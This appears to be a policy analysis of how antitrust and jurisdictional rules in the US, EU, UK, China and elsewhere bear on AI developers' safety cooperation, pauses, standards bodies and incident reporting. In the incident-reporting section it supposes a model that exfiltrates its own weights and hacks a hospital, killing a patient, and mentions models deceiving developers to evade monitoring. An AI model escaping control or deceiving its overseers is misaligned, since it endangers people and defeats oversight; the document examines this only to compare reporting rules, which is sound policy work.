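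Congress limited the Sherman Act's reach in 1982 through the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act. The Sherman Act covers export trade and trade between foreign countries only if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and only if that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim. This limit doesn't apply to imports into the United States.

The Supreme Court applied the 1982 statute in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), after vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world. Distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama had bought vitamins outside the United States and wanted to sue in American courts. The Court held that they couldn't if their losses were independent of the higher prices in America. The distributors then argued that their losses were connected to those prices, since the cartel could not have kept prices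 high abroad while vitamins were cheap in America. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2005 because it found the connection too indirect.

A German subscriber who gets a better model six months late would probably face the same obstacle and have to sue in Europe instead. The 1982 statute therefore protects developers from some US lawsuits by foreign plaintiffs, but not from lawsuits by their American customers.

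The EU has two tests for conduct outside its borders. According to Linklaters (2017), the Commission has jurisdiction if companies implement an agreement in the EU, or if their conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there. The implementation test comes from *Wood Pulp* (1988), in which producers outside the EU had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice reasoned that if jurisdiction depended only on where companies made an agreement, they could escape EU law by making it elsewhere.

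The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the effects test in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for paying computer makers to delay or cancel products that contained a rival's processors. Intel argued that its deals with Lenovo, a Chinese company, were outside the EU's reach because they concerned processors for delivery in China. The Court rejected this argument, holding that it was enough that the deals would probably affect Europe and that the Commission could consider Intel's whole strategy instead of measuring each deal separately. Evidence that some of the delayed computers had been meant for a sales region including Europe also counted against Intel. The Court sent the case back for other reasons, and the fine later fell, but the ruling on jurisdiction still stands.

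A pacing agreement made in San Francisco would easily meet this test if it delayed models that the developers would otherwise have sold in Europe. The developers couldn't avoid the problem by agreeing to leave the European market, because that would also be an agreement to limit sales there. Each developer could decide on its own to leave, but the European market seems a lot to give up for a legal defence.

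### An American waiver in Brussels, and the reverse

Some of the American companies in *Wood Pulp* already had an exemption at home because they belonged to an export association under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which lets American exporters cooperate on foreign sales without breaking the Sherman Act. They argued that the EU should respect that exemption. The Court replied that the Act permitted export cartels but did not require them, so US and EU law did not conflict. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings of collusion for lack of proof, but it did not withdraw its reasoning on the American exemption.

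The same reasoning would apply to a waiver for AI developers. If Congress wrote it that way, the waiver could stop lawsuits by the Justice Department, the states and American customers, but it would not bind the European Commission, national authorities in Europe or European customers. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would have the same limit, and the official transcripts of the developers' meetings could become useful evidence for a European investigation.

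European cover wouldn't protect the developers in the United States either. Even if the Commission declared under Article 10 that a joint pause was lawful, they would be in the same position as the London reinsurers, because a foreign authority would have approved of their conduct but not required it. An American judge might consider the Commission's reasoning but could still find the pause illegal under the per se rule.

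An exemption can still have some influence abroad. If Congress held hearings and concluded that only a joint pause could contain a particular danger, developers could cite the evidence from those hearings in trying to prove to the Commission that the pause was indispensable. They would also have to meet the other conditions of Article 101(3).

### When a government orders companies to fix prices

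The position changes if a government requires companies to make the agreement. The leading recent American case concerns vitamin C. Chinese companies supplied about 60% of the world market by 2001. American buyers sued in 2005, alleging that four Chinese manufacturers had fixed prices and restricted supply. The manufacturers largely accepted that they had, but said Chinese law required it. China's commerce ministry confirmed this in its first official appearance in an American court.

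Three of the manufacturers settled for a total of $33.5 million. In 2013 a jury found the fourth, Hebei Welcome, liable along with its parent company, and the judge ordered them to pay about $147.8 million after trebling the damages and adjusting for the settlements and legal fees. An appeals court threw out the award in 2016 because it thought American judges had to accept any reasonable account a foreign government gave of its own law.

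In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this was too deferential. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies*, judges do not have to accept a foreign government's account or ignore other evidence. One awkward piece of evidence in this case was China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports in 2002.

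The appeals court reconsidered the case and dismissed it in 2021, by two votes to one. Under the Chinese system, an exporter needed an official seal, called a chop, on each contract. The industry chamber gave the seal only if the price matched what the industry had agreed. The minimum was $3.35 a kilogram. But in June 2003 the manufacturers agreed on a floor of $9.20, which they all undercut within weeks. Judge Richard Wesley argued in dissent that Chinese law required only the minimum and that the companies had chosen to collude on higher prices. The majority thought the law also required them to coordinate their actual market prices, even if it let them choose the figure.

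The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit based its decision on comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. It first found that the companies couldn't obey both countries' laws, then weighed other factors. The companies were Chinese and had acted in China, and their government objected strongly to the lawsuit. The judges also thought the United States would expect the same respect from a Chinese court if the U.S. government had ordered American exporters to fix prices. The foreseeable harm to American buyers weighed against the companies. The court didn't decide whether the companies also had a defence of foreign sovereign compulsion, which would normally require them to show that they risked serious penalties if they disobeyed their government.

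American developers meeting in America would find it hard to use this defence, because most of the considerations that helped Hebei Welcome would count against them. A European law that capped each developer's computing power wouldn't create a conflict either, because a developer could obey the cap without making any agreement with its rivals. JD Supra's *Had Enough Vitamin C?* adds that other appeals courts may not follow the 2021 ruling. The consumers' lawsuit over the alleged AI slowdown is in California, where that ruling isn't binding.

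The defence could make a worldwide pause legally riskier for its American members. If China ordered its developers to join a pause with OpenAI and Anthropic, a court might excuse the Chinese companies but hold the American ones liable. Because liability is joint, the American companies could then have to pay for all the damage the group caused. A court might be less willing to excuse the Chinese companies if they had negotiated the pause in California, but the American companies couldn't count on that.

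### Ships that needed permission in several places

Container carriers have for decades made agreements that are subject to several competition laws. A round trip between Asia and northern Europe takes nearly three months, so a carrier needs about a dozen large ships to offer a weekly departure. Because few can fill that many on every route, carriers share space on one another's ships. Hill Dickinson's *Block exemption for liner shipping consortia expires and will not be renewed* describes vessel-sharing agreements under which carriers still set their prices independently.

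In the United States, the Shipping Act of 1984 lets carriers file such an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission. The agreement normally takes effect after 45 days and is then immune from antitrust enforcement, including private lawsuits. The Commission can ask a court to block an agreement that would unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. The Act also allows carriers to file agreements to discuss or fix their rates.

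European law used to be nearly as permissive. Until October 2008, the EU let carriers set joint rates through groups called conferences. After the EU withdrew that exemption, carriers on a route between Rotterdam and New York could no longer rely on their American immunity to agree on prices, because EU law also applied to the route, even though American law had not changed.

The EU kept a separate block exemption for consortia, the groups that run joint services. The European Commission (2023) says the exemption was meant to give carriers, especially smaller ones, legal certainty and to simplify supervision. EUbusiness' *Consortia Block Exemption Regulation* (2023) explains that under the 2009 version, a consortium could hold no more than 30% of the market. It could not fix prices or divide up customers, and it could limit capacity only to follow changes in supply and demand. Members also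 had to be free to leave with at most six months' notice, or twelve if the consortium was highly integrated.

The Commission could grant this exemption for only five years at a time. It extended the exemption in 2014 and 2020, then let it expire on 25 April 2024. Officials still thought joint services could be useful, but few consortia were small enough to qualify, and the exemption was no longer helping small carriers compete with large ones. Most consortia in the EU had already been cooperating without it.

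In the EU, carriers now have to assess their own agreements, as companies in other industries do, starting with the consortium's market share on each route. The general exemption for joint production, called the specialisation exemption, can apply up to a 20% share, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Navigating uncharted waters*. A larger consortium has to check whether its agreement restricts competition. If it does, the carriers need evidence that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3), such as figures showing that customers get more frequent sailings or lower prices. In the US, carriers can still file their agreements and receive antitrust immunity.

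One authority can stop an agreement that others have accepted, as happened with a shipping plan called P3. Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, then the three largest container carriers, wanted to run a joint network on the main routes between Asia, Europe and America. The American agency let the agreement proceed in March 2014, and the European Commission told the carriers in early June that it would not open an investigation. Two weeks later China's commerce ministry prohibited the plan under its merger rules, citing the carriers' combined share of about 47% of container capacity between Asia and Europe. The carriers gave up P3 worldwide, although all three were European. Maersk and MSC later went ahead with a smaller vessel-sharing agreement.

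AI developers' joint tests and incident reports could survive the loss of special protection, since some shipping consortia kept working together without an exemption. The shipping example is less encouraging for a pause in AI development, because carriers share ships to offer more departures, and even the old exemption did not allow them to agree on general limits to capacity.

### Airlines and joint conditions

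Authorities with different powers can coordinate their decisions about one agreement, as they have with airline alliances. The US Department of Transportation can grant antitrust immunity to international alliances that set fares and schedules together. The European Commission has no equivalent power, so it examines the same alliances under Article 101. Airlines also cooperate on safety, as Lehane pointed out, but their antitrust immunity mostly covers commercial cooperation.

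British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia needed both the European Commission and the US Department of Transportation to accept their joint transatlantic business. In July 2010 the Commission closed its case after the airlines promised to give competitors access to take-off and landing slots at London airports. Within days the department granted antitrust immunity, also with conditions on slots. Each authority applied its own law, but their officials had been in contact while working on the decisions, and the airlines did not face contradictory orders.

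An AI standards body could ask authorities to coordinate in the same way on access to testing. If both the Commission and an American agency required the body to let outsiders take the release test on equal terms, one set of rules could satisfy both. Coordination is harder when one authority wants to forbid the agreement altogether, as China did with P3.

### Britain and its environmental guidance

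Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a standards body would have to account for British law from the start. The Competition Act 1998 closely resembles Article 101, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has decided cases separately since Britain left the EU. For example, it conducted its own review of the shipping exemption Britain had inherited, and issued a provisional decision in November 2023 (UK government, *UK competition law*, 2023). The British exemption lapsed on the same day as the European one.

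The CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements could serve as a model for AI. British law has the same fair-share condition as Article 101(3), but for agreements that fight climate change, the CMA is willing to count the benefits to all British consumers, because climate change is an exceptional threat that affects everyone. If airlines agreed to use cleaner fuel and fares rose, the benefits to people who never fly would count too.

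A catastrophic AI accident would also harm people who don't use AI models, so the CMA could reasonably extend this approach to agreements to prevent one. It would need to write new guidance, since the existing text covers only the environment. Developers would still have to prove the benefits and show that their agreement was indispensable, as they would in the EU.

The guidance also lets companies discuss a planned agreement with the CMA. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies resolve the ones it raises, it promises not to fine them later, provided they did not withhold relevant information. But that promise doesn't bind the courts, so British customers can still sue for damages, including through class actions that cover everyone in the country who has not opted out.

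### China, Canada and Australia

China's Anti-Monopoly Law also applies to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in the Chinese market. It expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, and a pacing agreement fits that description fairly well. Article 20 exempts several kinds of agreement, including those that improve technology, unify product standards, or serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. For these, companies must also show that the agreement will not seriously restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits.

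A common safety test could plausibly qualify as a product standard, but a pause would have to rely on the public interest, or on a clause that lets the State Council, China's cabinet, recognise other grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so an agreement between them might have little effect on the market there. The question would become pressing if Chinese developers joined, which Amodei's third step could eventually lead to.

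Canada, where Cohere is based, treats some of these agreements as crimes. Competitors who agree to limit the production or supply of a product can face up to 14 years in prison, though the law has a defence for restrictions needed to carry out a wider lawful agreement. Since 2024, Canada's competition commissioner has been able to certify agreements to protect the environment. Once a certified agreement is registered, the criminal ban doesn't apply to it, so private plaintiffs can't use that ban to claim damages. Parliament could create a similar certificate for AI safety agreements.

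Australia's competition commission can authorise an agreement on any subject if its public benefits, economic or otherwise, outweigh the harm. An authorisation protects companies from legal action by both the commission and private parties, and the commission can grant a temporary one while it considers the case. During the pandemic, it did so within days for supermarkets that wanted to coordinate supplies. AI developers could apply under the existing law, but an Australian authorisation wouldn't protect them in California.

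### Aligning the laws

Governments could pass parallel exemptions, each protecting the same agreement under its own law, as they did for the international oil-sharing scheme of the 1970s. American oil companies received immunity for the scheme, and the European Commission exempted the companies' part in it from EU competition law in 1983 and renewed the exemption in 1994. The scheme was a good candidate because governments had already agreed by treaty when companies should share oil and how much. AI developers would need something equally precise, and the nearest equivalent to the Commission's exemption would now be a declaration under Article 10.

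Parallel exemptions can bind private plaintiffs in each country if that country's law says so. But the agreement has to satisfy the strictest conditions set by any jurisdiction. If Congress protected a pause for one year but the Commission accepted only four months, members would have to release their models in Europe after four months or risk liability under EU competition law. An exemption could also lapse in one country while the agreement continued in the others, as happened in shipping.

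Coordinated guidance would be quicker. In July 2024 the Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement about competition in AI, which set out shared concerns but left each authority to make its own decisions. They could also publish a common list of acceptable ways to share incident reports. In shipping, officials already compare their approaches every two years at a Global Regulatory Maritime Summit, according to the European Commission. Such guidance would influence the authorities that signed it but would not bind private plaintiffs.

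The United States and the EU also have two cooperation agreements on competition enforcement, but these help developers less than they seem to. Under the 1991 agreement, each side tells the other about cases that affect the other's interests and takes those interests into account. Either side can also ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory. The 1998 agreement explains when the side making a request should normally pause its own investigation and leave the case to the other. In the best-known request, in 1997, American officials asked the Commission to investigate whether European airlines were favouring their own flight-booking system over an American one.

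These agreements mainly help authorities enforce competition law, and neither exempts companies from it. They could spare a standards body two investigations at once, or let US officials explain to EU officials why a safety programme mattered. But they do not change either side's law or bind private plaintiffs.

A treaty could do more, depending on how governments wrote it and brought it into force. In the United States, Congress could implement it through a statute that would bind private plaintiffs. An agreement signed by the President alone probably couldn't override the Sherman Act. In the EU, a treaty with other countries binds the Commission and the member states but ranks below the EU's founding treaties, so it could not by itself override Article 101.

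Governments could avoid this difficulty by putting the limits on AI development in the treaty and turning them into national laws that each developer must obey. Developers would then not need to agree among themselves on how fast to go, and the standards body could limit itself to checking whether they complied. A treaty might also help in an American court before Congress had acted on it, because judges can weigh the existence of a treaty on the subject as one factor when they consider comity.

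## Why is it hard to write one safety standard for several jurisdictions?

A global AI safety standard would be much less useful if developers that followed it still broke safety laws in the countries where they sell their models, even if every competition authority approved of the body that set it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, lists four elements that these laws have in common: a written safety plan, publication of at least part of it, a search for dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risks. But the laws differ on which developers they cover, what counts as an incident and who checks the results, and a standard has to be precise about all three.

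### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice adds detail and requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

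California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before two members of Congress published a federal draft in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

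That draft led to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill, which has not become law, would require large developers to have safety plans and annual audits, and the very largest to undergo continuous assessment by a government-licensed verifier. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

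The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is much shorter. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

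China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch.

| Rules | Who is covered | What developers must assess | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
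| California | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risks, against the developer's own thresholds | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | No compulsory outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
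| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for developers with high revenue and AI spending | Catastrophic risks, under federal minimum requirements | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual auditor; licensed verifier for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | None | An external auditor or evaluator | None |
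| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China, whatever their size | Training data and answers, against a list of 31 risks | Usually 4 hours for a significant cybersecurity incident | The provider or an outside assessor, then the regulator | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

Even the thresholds differ, so the same model or developer can be above one and below another. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but falls below every American threshold. A young developer that has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as "large" under the federal bill, which requires revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in that time. It would not count as large in California, because it has never earned $500 million in a year.

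The penalties differ even more. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum EU fine is €1.5 billion, while California can fine it $1 million per violation. A developer that can't satisfy both sets of rules at once will probably prioritize the EU's.

A standards body could resolve many differences between jurisdictions by adopting the strictest version of each rule: the lowest computing threshold, the longest list of risks and the shortest deadline. But this would impose duties on small developers whom American lawmakers deliberately exempted, and those developers would have good reason to suspect that their larger competitors wanted this result.

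Some requirements also can't go into a worldwide standard. The first group of risks on the Chinese list concerns content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert state power. European and American developers would be unlikely to accept a political test in a safety standard. The body could leave such content to national rules and write common tests only for dangers that all governments recognise. China's voluntary AI safety framework of 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, so a Chinese version of those tests is conceivable.

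### Agreeing on what is safe enough

Developers and regulators could use the same test and still disagree about whether the result is acceptable. Suppose a model completes 4 of 10 simulated attacks on a power grid. In California, the developer compares this result with the limit in its own published plan. Under the EU code, the developer also decides in advance how much risk to accept, but must justify that level to the AI Office. Under the federal bill, a licensed verifier would assess whether, with the precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass the federal assessment with a result that the AI Office considered too dangerous.

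The tests are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework, objecting that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control, self-improvement, or even help with cyberattacks and weapons. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. In a letter to the prime minister in November, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

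This is both an obstacle to a common body and an argument for one, since governments developing tests separately would duplicate much of the work. But it limits what the body can sensibly promise at first. The body could standardise how developers run a test and report the result, and let each government decide which results are acceptable.

Governments might not accept the body's auditors either. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify outside auditors, but under the federal bill a new Commerce Department official would license verifiers and would have to find each one independent of the AI industry. A certificate from a body that three developers founded wouldn't replace that licence. The official could still accept the body's test methods if the verifier using them was independent.

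### One incident, four sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue sells the same model in Europe and the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a copy running inside the company has sent its own weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt so far. On 10 March, they learn that this copy has broken into a Dublin hospital's computers and that a patient has died as a result.

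The table shows when the developer would have to report, assuming for comparison that the FRONTIER Act was already in force.

| Rules | After the weights leave on 1 March | After the news of the death on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | By 6 March | By 20 March, or 12 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| California | Probably no report | By 25 March, or 11 March if more lives are in imminent danger |
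| New York | Probably no report | By 13 March |
| FRONTIER Act | By 9 a.m. on 4 March | By 13 March at the latest, if this counts as a new incident |

Differences in definitions cause more trouble than differences in deadlines. Under the EU code, a model copying its own weights to an external location is a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. In California, stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, and New York has largely followed this definition. California also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The two states could therefore learn of the escape nine days after it happened, and only because someone had died. The federal bill keeps the deception category and drops the injury requirement for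 stolen weights and loss of control.

The deadlines also start running at different moments. Under the EU code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the federal bill, it starts when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer whose engineers suspect its model on Monday but confirm its involvement on Thursday could therefore miss the federal deadline before the EU period has started.

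Members of a standards body could agree to report everything to everyone within 72 hours. This would meet most of the deadlines, though not those of one or two days. It would also produce many reports that no law requires, and these might be less protected from disclosure. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, but the text reproduced by CounselStack covers reports that developers submit under the relevant section, so a voluntary report about an escape that injured nobody might not qualify. The same provisions let state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign regulators or private bodies, so the standards body would have to get its information from the developers.

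A common form for incident reports would be a more useful contribution. The federal bill requires the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model, and European officials need much the same facts. Governments could then agree to accept one another's reports. California's emergency office can already accept a report made under a federal law that is at least as strict as the state's own, but it has no such power for reports made to the EU.

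Governments may take years to agree on definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 US law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

### How a private standard gains legal force

A standard that companies write has no legal force of its own. It gains some when a government refers to it in a law, when a treaty requires governments to prefer it, or when following it counts as evidence that a company has met its duties.

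The most recognised way to set an international standard is through ISO and the IEC, two private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, in 2023. Companies send experts to their national bodies, but only the bodies vote, with one vote per country. A draft passes if two-thirds of the countries taking an active part approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, by which time the AI models it was written for will be out of date.

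An outside organisation can save time by submitting a finished text for an international vote. Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, went through this process after Ecma, an industry standards body, adopted it in 2006. The format failed its first vote in 2007 and passed a second in 2008, amid complaints that companies had packed national committees with Microsoft's business partners. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. An AI body could try the same process, but it would probably face the same suspicion if three companies wrote the text.

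The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments that regulate a product to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule to challenge an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines", and the EU lost the case in 2002.

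A later dispute shows which bodies count as international. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" label for tuna on a standard from a regional conservation agreement. The WTO's appeal judges disagreed in 2012 because new countries could join that agreement only by invitation. An international standards body must be open to at least all WTO members. An AI body confined to democratic countries, as in the second step of Amodei's plan, would fail this test. Any country, including China, could then ignore its standards without breaking this rule.

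WTO law would be of limited help even to an open body. The agreement covers goods, but most customers use frontier models as an online service, and the corresponding rule for services is weaker. Governments can also invoke national security. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases.

In the United States, a private standard could enter the law more directly. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", and California's law contains a similar requirement. Neither would make a particular standard compulsory, but if most developers followed the body's standard, a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why. Federal agencies must also generally use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, so the Commerce Department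 might draw on the body's text when setting minimum requirements.

### Why the EU cannot simply adopt an industry standard

The EU gives standards stronger legal effects, but it controls more tightly who writes them. For now, a harmonised standard has to come from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks the text against its request and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after that publication. An authority then has to disprove compliance before it can penalise a developer that follows the standard. The Commission's first request under the AI Act covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models.

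A text from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not have this effect, however good it was, because none of the official bodies had adopted it at the Commission's request. One reason for the restriction is that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court of Justice held this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), after a builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that it blamed for cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The dispute depended on a European standard for such stone. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting process. If the Commission accepted texts that it had neither requested nor checked, three American companies would in effect be writing EU law.

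The EU has also become warier of letting companies vote on standards. Unlike CEN and CENELEC, ETSI lets companies join directly, and many of its members are subsidiaries of foreign firms. Since 2023, only national standards bodies may make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests, such as whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the final text.

Jurisdictions may also need a standard to cover different risks. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee on AI therefore began writing a separate quality management standard instead of relying on the international one. A frontier AI standard that mainly covered cyberattacks and weapons could also be too narrow for the EU, because the EU code requires developers to assess manipulation as well.

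The industry body would still have ways to influence EU rules. ISO could adopt its standard, and the European standards bodies could then adopt the ISO text under long-standing cooperation agreements, if it fitted a Commission request. The Commission could also copy parts of the standard into "common specifications", which it writes when suitable harmonised standards are missing and which give the same presumption of conformity. The quickest route would be for the Commission to draw on the body's tests when it next updates the code of practice. In each case, a public authority or an official standards body would decide the final text.

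### American opposition to binding rules

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments and has resisted binding state laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It failed in the state senate, but Fiefia plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories of the White House accord did agree, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

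Congress may not produce a single American standard either. Rep. Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the July version barred states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal rules would then be a minimum, and a developer would still have to check each state's law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the panel Keith covered that inconsistent state requirements are especially hard on small businesses.

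The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can pass the revised bill in the House next year, but they will need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If President Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of each chamber. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate.

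### China and the proposed Manchester Compact

China objects to others writing the rules without it. Its 2023 global AI governance initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to host in Shanghai. The complaint serves China's interests, but it is partly right about the companies' plan, since a body with three American founders could not claim to speak for the world. Admitting China would create another problem, because the tests for cyberattacks and weapons describe how to draw out abilities that governments want to keep from their rivals. The body could share the standard widely and restrict the most sensitive test questions.

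Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to negotiate through the G20, whose members include China, the United States and the EU. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he offered Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point, at which it might improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. Under the compact, humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

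Hassabis supported Prime Minister Burnham on X the next day and called AI regulation and governance "very important", according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Amodei also welcomed Burnham's call and said no company or country could do this alone, as Omni's *Burnham manar till global uppslutning mot AI-hot* reports. President Trump is harder to persuade. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's call with Trump's statement in September that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs.

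The four guardrails are general enough that most governments could sign them without changing their laws, which makes agreement easier but the compact less useful. G20 agreements are not legally binding, but they can still lead to legislation. In 2010, G20 leaders endorsed new international rules on how much capital banks must hold. The rules had no legal force, but the United States and the EU both wrote versions of them into law. Banks still complain about the differences between those versions. A compact on AI could work the same way if it included something precise, such as a common definition of a serious incident.

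Much therefore depends on the technical standards, which Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute is well placed to write them, since its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year. But Burnham hopes to have the compact signed in November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If the companies' own body opens on schedule, it could have most of a year to get developers used to its tests before governments agree on theirs.

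## Does antitrust risk actually hold back safety cooperation?

Antitrust law probably holds back some safety cooperation, but less than the developers' requests for legal cover imply. Without an exemption, rivals have exchanged warnings, tested each other's models and begun planning a standards body. Fear of antitrust liability seems to matter most when they consider acting together against outsiders who copy their models, or agreeing on delays. Most of the evidence of this fear comes from people who want the law changed, and nobody has measured how much cooperation the law prevents.

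### What developers and their lawyers report

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that the law deters cooperation. According to the article, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hinder their collaboration on security. aicentral reports that Anthropic has said clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. Off the record, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' own lawyers.

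Antitrust risk could delay or prevent safety warnings between competitors. A researcher who finds a weakness that probably affects a competitor's model might want to tell the competitor's researchers that day. The company's lawyers can't approve this quickly because the answer depends on the details. A busy researcher may give up, and a small company may have no lawyer to ask. Review letters take months, and researchers who exchange urgent messages usually have no formal agreement to notify under the research statute. The Supreme Court acknowledged a similar problem in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about criminal liability. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the Court's concern that businesses afraid of prosecution might avoid useful conduct close to the legal line.

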